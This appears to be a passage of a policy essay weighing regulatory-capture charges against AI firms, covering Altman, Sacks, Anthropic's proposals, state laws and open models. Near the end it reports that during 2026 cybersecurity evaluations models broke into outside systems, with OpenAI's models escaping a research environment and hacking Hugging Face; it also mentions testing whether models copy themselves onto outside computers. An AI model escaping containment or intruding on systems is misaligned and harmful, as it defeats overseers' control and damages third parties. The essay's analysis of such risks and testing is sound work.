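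Large companies do not always want regulation, either. At a closed Senate forum in the week of Gurley's talk, every technology executive present raised a hand when Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, asked whether the government needed to regulate AI. But Lazzaro also reported that, according to critics, large technology companies were lobbying against AI rules or trying to shape them to do the companies little harm and perhaps some good. An incumbent's position on a particular threshold, deadline or testing requirement is much better evidence of whom it expects the rule to help than its support for regulation in general.

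### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how people with opposite motives can back the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could stay quiet or help pay for the politicians' campaigns.

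Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the bootleggers and Baptists model to AI in a June 2023 essay. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation created what he called a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from startups and open-source competition. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed AI was dangerous. Sacks's charge would make Altman a bootlegger, although one person can be both. Sutskever, for example, had given both a competitive reason and a safety reason for the same decision.

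The model helps explain why a rule passes, but it cannot show whether the rule's supporters are right about the danger. A bootlegger would back the Sunday ban whether or not liquor ruined lives, so his support is no evidence either way. Likewise, if Altman would have asked for a license whatever he believed about the risks, his request should not make anyone more or less worried about AI. His motive affects only how much weight his word deserves, and the case for danger has to rest on other evidence.

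Hinton is a good test because it is hard to cast him as a bootlegger, someone who supports regulation because he would profit from it. His warning did not obviously help any company selling AI systems, and after leaving Google he had no company of his own to protect from competitors. Even if Sacks was entirely right about Altman, that would not make Hinton's reasons for worry any stronger or weaker.

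Hinton's sincerity also has limits as evidence. He could be honestly mistaken about the danger, or he could be right about it and licensing could still fail to help, just as people went on drinking after the Baptists got shops closed on Sundays.

A real danger can also lead to a badly designed rule. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal power plants had to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur western coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining interests wanted to stop power companies from switching to western coal. Requiring scrubbers at every new plant removed much of the reason to switch. Sulfur pollution did harm people, but the rule favored eastern coal producers over a cheaper way to reduce it. This is a reason to judge the parts of Altman's proposal separately. A test of whether a model can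 copy itself onto outside computers directly addresses one of Hinton's fears. Requiring developers of small open-source models to pay for the same audits as GPT-4 would do much more for OpenAI's market position than for safety.

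## What later events say about the disputed claims

### Altman's motives

OpenAI was arguing for lighter rules in Europe before Altman called for AI licensing in Washington. The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, which Time magazine published in June 2023, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

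OpenAI appears to have welcomed regulation only where it could choose the kind, though its positions on the European and American rules are compatible. The European draft threatened products it was already selling, while Altman wanted the American license for models more capable than those of 2023. He had made that distinction in front of the senators, but a company that wanted rules that would not yet affect it would have made it too.

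California's SB 1047 offered a better test in 2024. The bill, which the legislature passed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Altman had said a law should spare small developers, and this one would have done little to hold them back. OpenAI's opposition therefore fits poorly with both Altman's enthusiasm for regulation and the theory that he wanted to burden startups. It looks more like ordinary reluctance to accept binding rules.

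Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing about competition with China. This time he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". When Senator Ted Cruz raised the idea of prior government approval, Altman called it "disastrous", the Washington Post reported. Goldman (2025) writes in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* that Altman's 2023 testimony had mentioned safety dozens of times and that the topic was notably absent in 2025. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced that it was taking Stargate, its $500 billion data center project, to other countries, so it had a lot to lose from delay.

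By July 2026 Altman was again proposing a gatekeeper, this time a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that on November 30 he and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold.

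Altman's position has changed along with Washington's main concern, which was safety in 2023, China in 2025 and cyberattacks in 2026. But the models also became far more dangerous over those years, so a sincere person might have changed position the same way between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 testimony is the hardest for both Sacks and Altman's defenders to explain. OpenAI had more close competitors by then than in 2023, so if it wanted to use a license against them, it had more reason to ask for one. The record shows that OpenAI's interests influenced which rules it would accept, but not that Altman asked for a license to shut out startups.

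### Safety rules and competition

Congress never enacted the license, so nobody has been able to measure its effect on competition. Eleven weeks after leading AI companies renewed their calls for regulation in September 2026, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement".

Some states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same revenue figure. Neither law requires developers to get permission first, and a company like MosaicML in 2023 would have no obligations under either.

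Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023. By July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. So OpenAI's head start did not keep others out. But none of these companies needed a license to get started, and SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so their success is poor evidence of how much an approval requirement would have hindered them.

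The best measurements of how regulation affects competition come from another field. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and covers companies of almost every size. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and recorded which outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, they used before and after the law took effect. The sites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted among advertising vendors.

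Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. Their *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) estimated that the EU privacy law drove out about a third of the apps and that the number of new apps then fell by half.

Both studies support Sacks's warning about rules that apply to everyone. They are much weaker evidence against a rule that applies only above a high threshold, because the GDPR gave small firms few exemptions. But the website study suggests that customers can move to large suppliers on their own, which a threshold might not prevent. For example, a hospital worried about its legal exposure may prefer to buy from OpenAI even if the law exempts OpenAI's small competitors.

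### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks, who had become White House AI and crypto czar that year, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said the company agreed with the administration on many issues and made its policy arguments in a "fact-forward way", according to the technology news site The Decoder. The site linked the dispute to Anthropic's support for SB 53.

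SB 53 is a poor example of capture because its heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. Sacks had a better case against state regulation in general, since following different rules in every state is harder for companies with few lawyers than for companies with many.

By March 2026 Sacks had left the czar's post and become co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. He said on All-In that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would go to Washington before releasing a model or selling AI chips abroad. But he acknowledged that its motive might be ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors, according to the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026). That would make Anthropic more of a Baptist, who sincerely believes in the regulation, than a bootlegger, who profits from it. The rules Anthropic wanted could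 still help large companies, but Sacks would have to show that from the rules themselves, not from Anthropic's motive.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had first supported disclosure laws because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have missed them while creating pointless paperwork. He thought the risks were now clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, an outside body would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed or have it withdrawn.

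Parts of this plan address what Sacks had said in 2023 about political connections. Officials could block a model only for those four dangers, and the law would include protections against favoritism. Private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects could do the testing instead of an agency.

Anthropic also tried to exempt small companies. Its proposal covered only developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, The Decoder reported. A startup whose main expense was a $20 million training run would be exempt, but a challenger that spent more than $1 billion a year on research could be covered before it had any sales.

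In August Amodei replied to the capture charge on X, writing that Anthropic tried to make proposals that slowed the frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing, which is high with or without regulation. Sacks answered that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting in long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. He thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

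Kahn (2026) mostly sided with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He conceded that restaurant chains cope with regulation more easily than family businesses do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less useful for frontier AI, where entry costs far more and a few extra burdens could matter more.

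Amodei expanded his plan on November 30. He had told *60 Minutes* a year earlier that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves, as Fortune (2026) noted. In the new essay Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- independent evaluators working inside the companies;
- a speed limit on using AI to build better AI;
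- control over the pace of frontier development.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He wanted the law to apply to everyone, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. He said audits and assessments were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models businesses were starting to use. He also criticized the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that leading models took about 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times as many, so the rule would reach developers well behind the frontier.

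This is a strong objection to a threshold based on compute alone. It is much weaker if the law keeps Anthropic's June test of revenue or research spending, because a small company would then be exempt however much compute it used. The speed limit would also be an odd way to pursue regulatory capture, because it would restrain the companies with the strongest models most and give those behind them time to catch up.

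Other critics doubted Anthropic for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was asking for a slower race while winning it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought the appeal might be sincere but would also give the leading laboratories useful time to deal with the effects of their own rapid progress. Anthropic did voluntarily delay training its next model by six weeks and promise not to use a new frontier model to improve future ones for the first 14 days. Häggström (2026), who wanted development to stop, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14 days were so inadequate he was nearly speechless. Such a small concession does little to establish Anthropic's sincerity. The six-week delay is better evidence, because its competitors had not agreed to match it.

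### Whether regulation came too early

Sacks's 2023 claim that regulation was premature became the Trump administration's position. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing" over safety would not win the race for AI. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

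Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did much to change that position. Amodei wrote that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and could put banks, infrastructure and national security at risk. He had an obvious interest in describing his company's model as historic, but the government also took the danger seriously. In May 2026 the White House began moving toward government testing before release. An executive order gave the government a larger role, though Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to go further and make testing mandatory.

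Over the summer Washington intervened twice to restrict or delay frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios reported that officials who publicly rejected "an FDA for AI" admitted in private that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. In June the administration temporarily limited foreign access to Fable 5, and the British government began to assess what losing such models would cost its economy. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes the plan the White House had by August to vet frontier models before wide release. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29.

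This kind of improvised approval has some of the problems Sacks feared an agency would have. A company cannot prepare for a test that officials have not published, and personal access to those officials becomes more valuable. A law with written standards and a deadline could reduce both problems.

Disclosures in July 2026 also showed that testing highly capable models before release can itself do damage. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's models escaped a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Palihapitiya's 2023 plan had assumed that an agency could safely observe a model in a sandbox. Rules that take effect only at release are too late to prevent this kind of damage, which supports the parts of Amodei's plan that apply during development, especially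 placing evaluators inside the companies.

Sacks did not change his mind. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and he left safety to the developers. He had a good case about 2023, and even Amodei thought a detailed law written then would probably have targeted the wrong things. The mistake was to treat this as a reason for the government to do nothing. It could have hired specialists and practiced testing without delaying any product, and it would then have had less to improvise when Mythos arrived.

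### Open models from China

Kimi K3, an open-source frontier model built by the Chinese company Moonshot, is the clearest example of Friedberg's 2023 argument about borders. An American licensing requirement could have stopped American companies from selling access to the model, but it could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing it.

The release divided the industry. On July 24 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that open models give developers and cybersecurity defenders better tools. He got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter in support. That Google and OpenAI signed is some evidence against Gurley's claim that the leading companies wanted to suppress open models, although signing a letter is easy and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

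Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He did not ask for a general ban on open models, and in August he said the rules should leave room for them. Controls on chips and distillation would act before a model exists, which makes them more promising than trying to track copies afterward. But they only slow foreign developers down, and they can't affect Kimi K3, which already exists.

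Sacks thought regulation would eventually eliminate open models in the United States. On the August 21 episode of All-In, he criticized the industry standards body that Demis Hassabis had proposed. It was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokerages fund FINRA and generally have to join before they can deal with the public. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Sacks said FINRA protected big banks from startups and that a version for AI would amount to a government agency with the power to approve models.

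Sacks called the proposal a "Trojan horse", as Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported. He predicted that voluntary standards would become law and that regulators would then demand the same safeguards from open and closed models. Open models could not meet demands for monitoring or recall, he argued, so the government would shut them off. He preferred published research, open technical standards and existing liability law.

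Part of this prediction was already public, because Hassabis had said that voluntary reviews could become mandatory. The rest depends on how Congress writes the law. Developers can test open models for dangerous abilities before release, just as they can test closed ones, so a testing requirement, unlike a recall requirement, would not have to ban open release. The best reason to test open models carefully is that they cannot be recalled, so a mistake is permanent.

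The other hosts had moved closer to Sacks. Friedberg said that once AI could improve itself, a lab would need only chips, power and an internet connection, and could move to whichever country regulated it least. Calacanis joined Palihapitiya in criticizing limits on data center construction in Texas and Pennsylvania. The hosts blamed these limits on exaggerated fear of AI.

Palihapitiya changed his position the most. He had proposed an approval body in 2023, but now warned that foreign investment in the United States would "go off of a cliff" under overly restrictive rules, and compared the danger to China's crackdown on its own technology companies. He also praised open models because outsiders can examine how they behave. He objected only to excessive regulation, so he could still have supported a quick and limited approval process, but he no longer argued for one.
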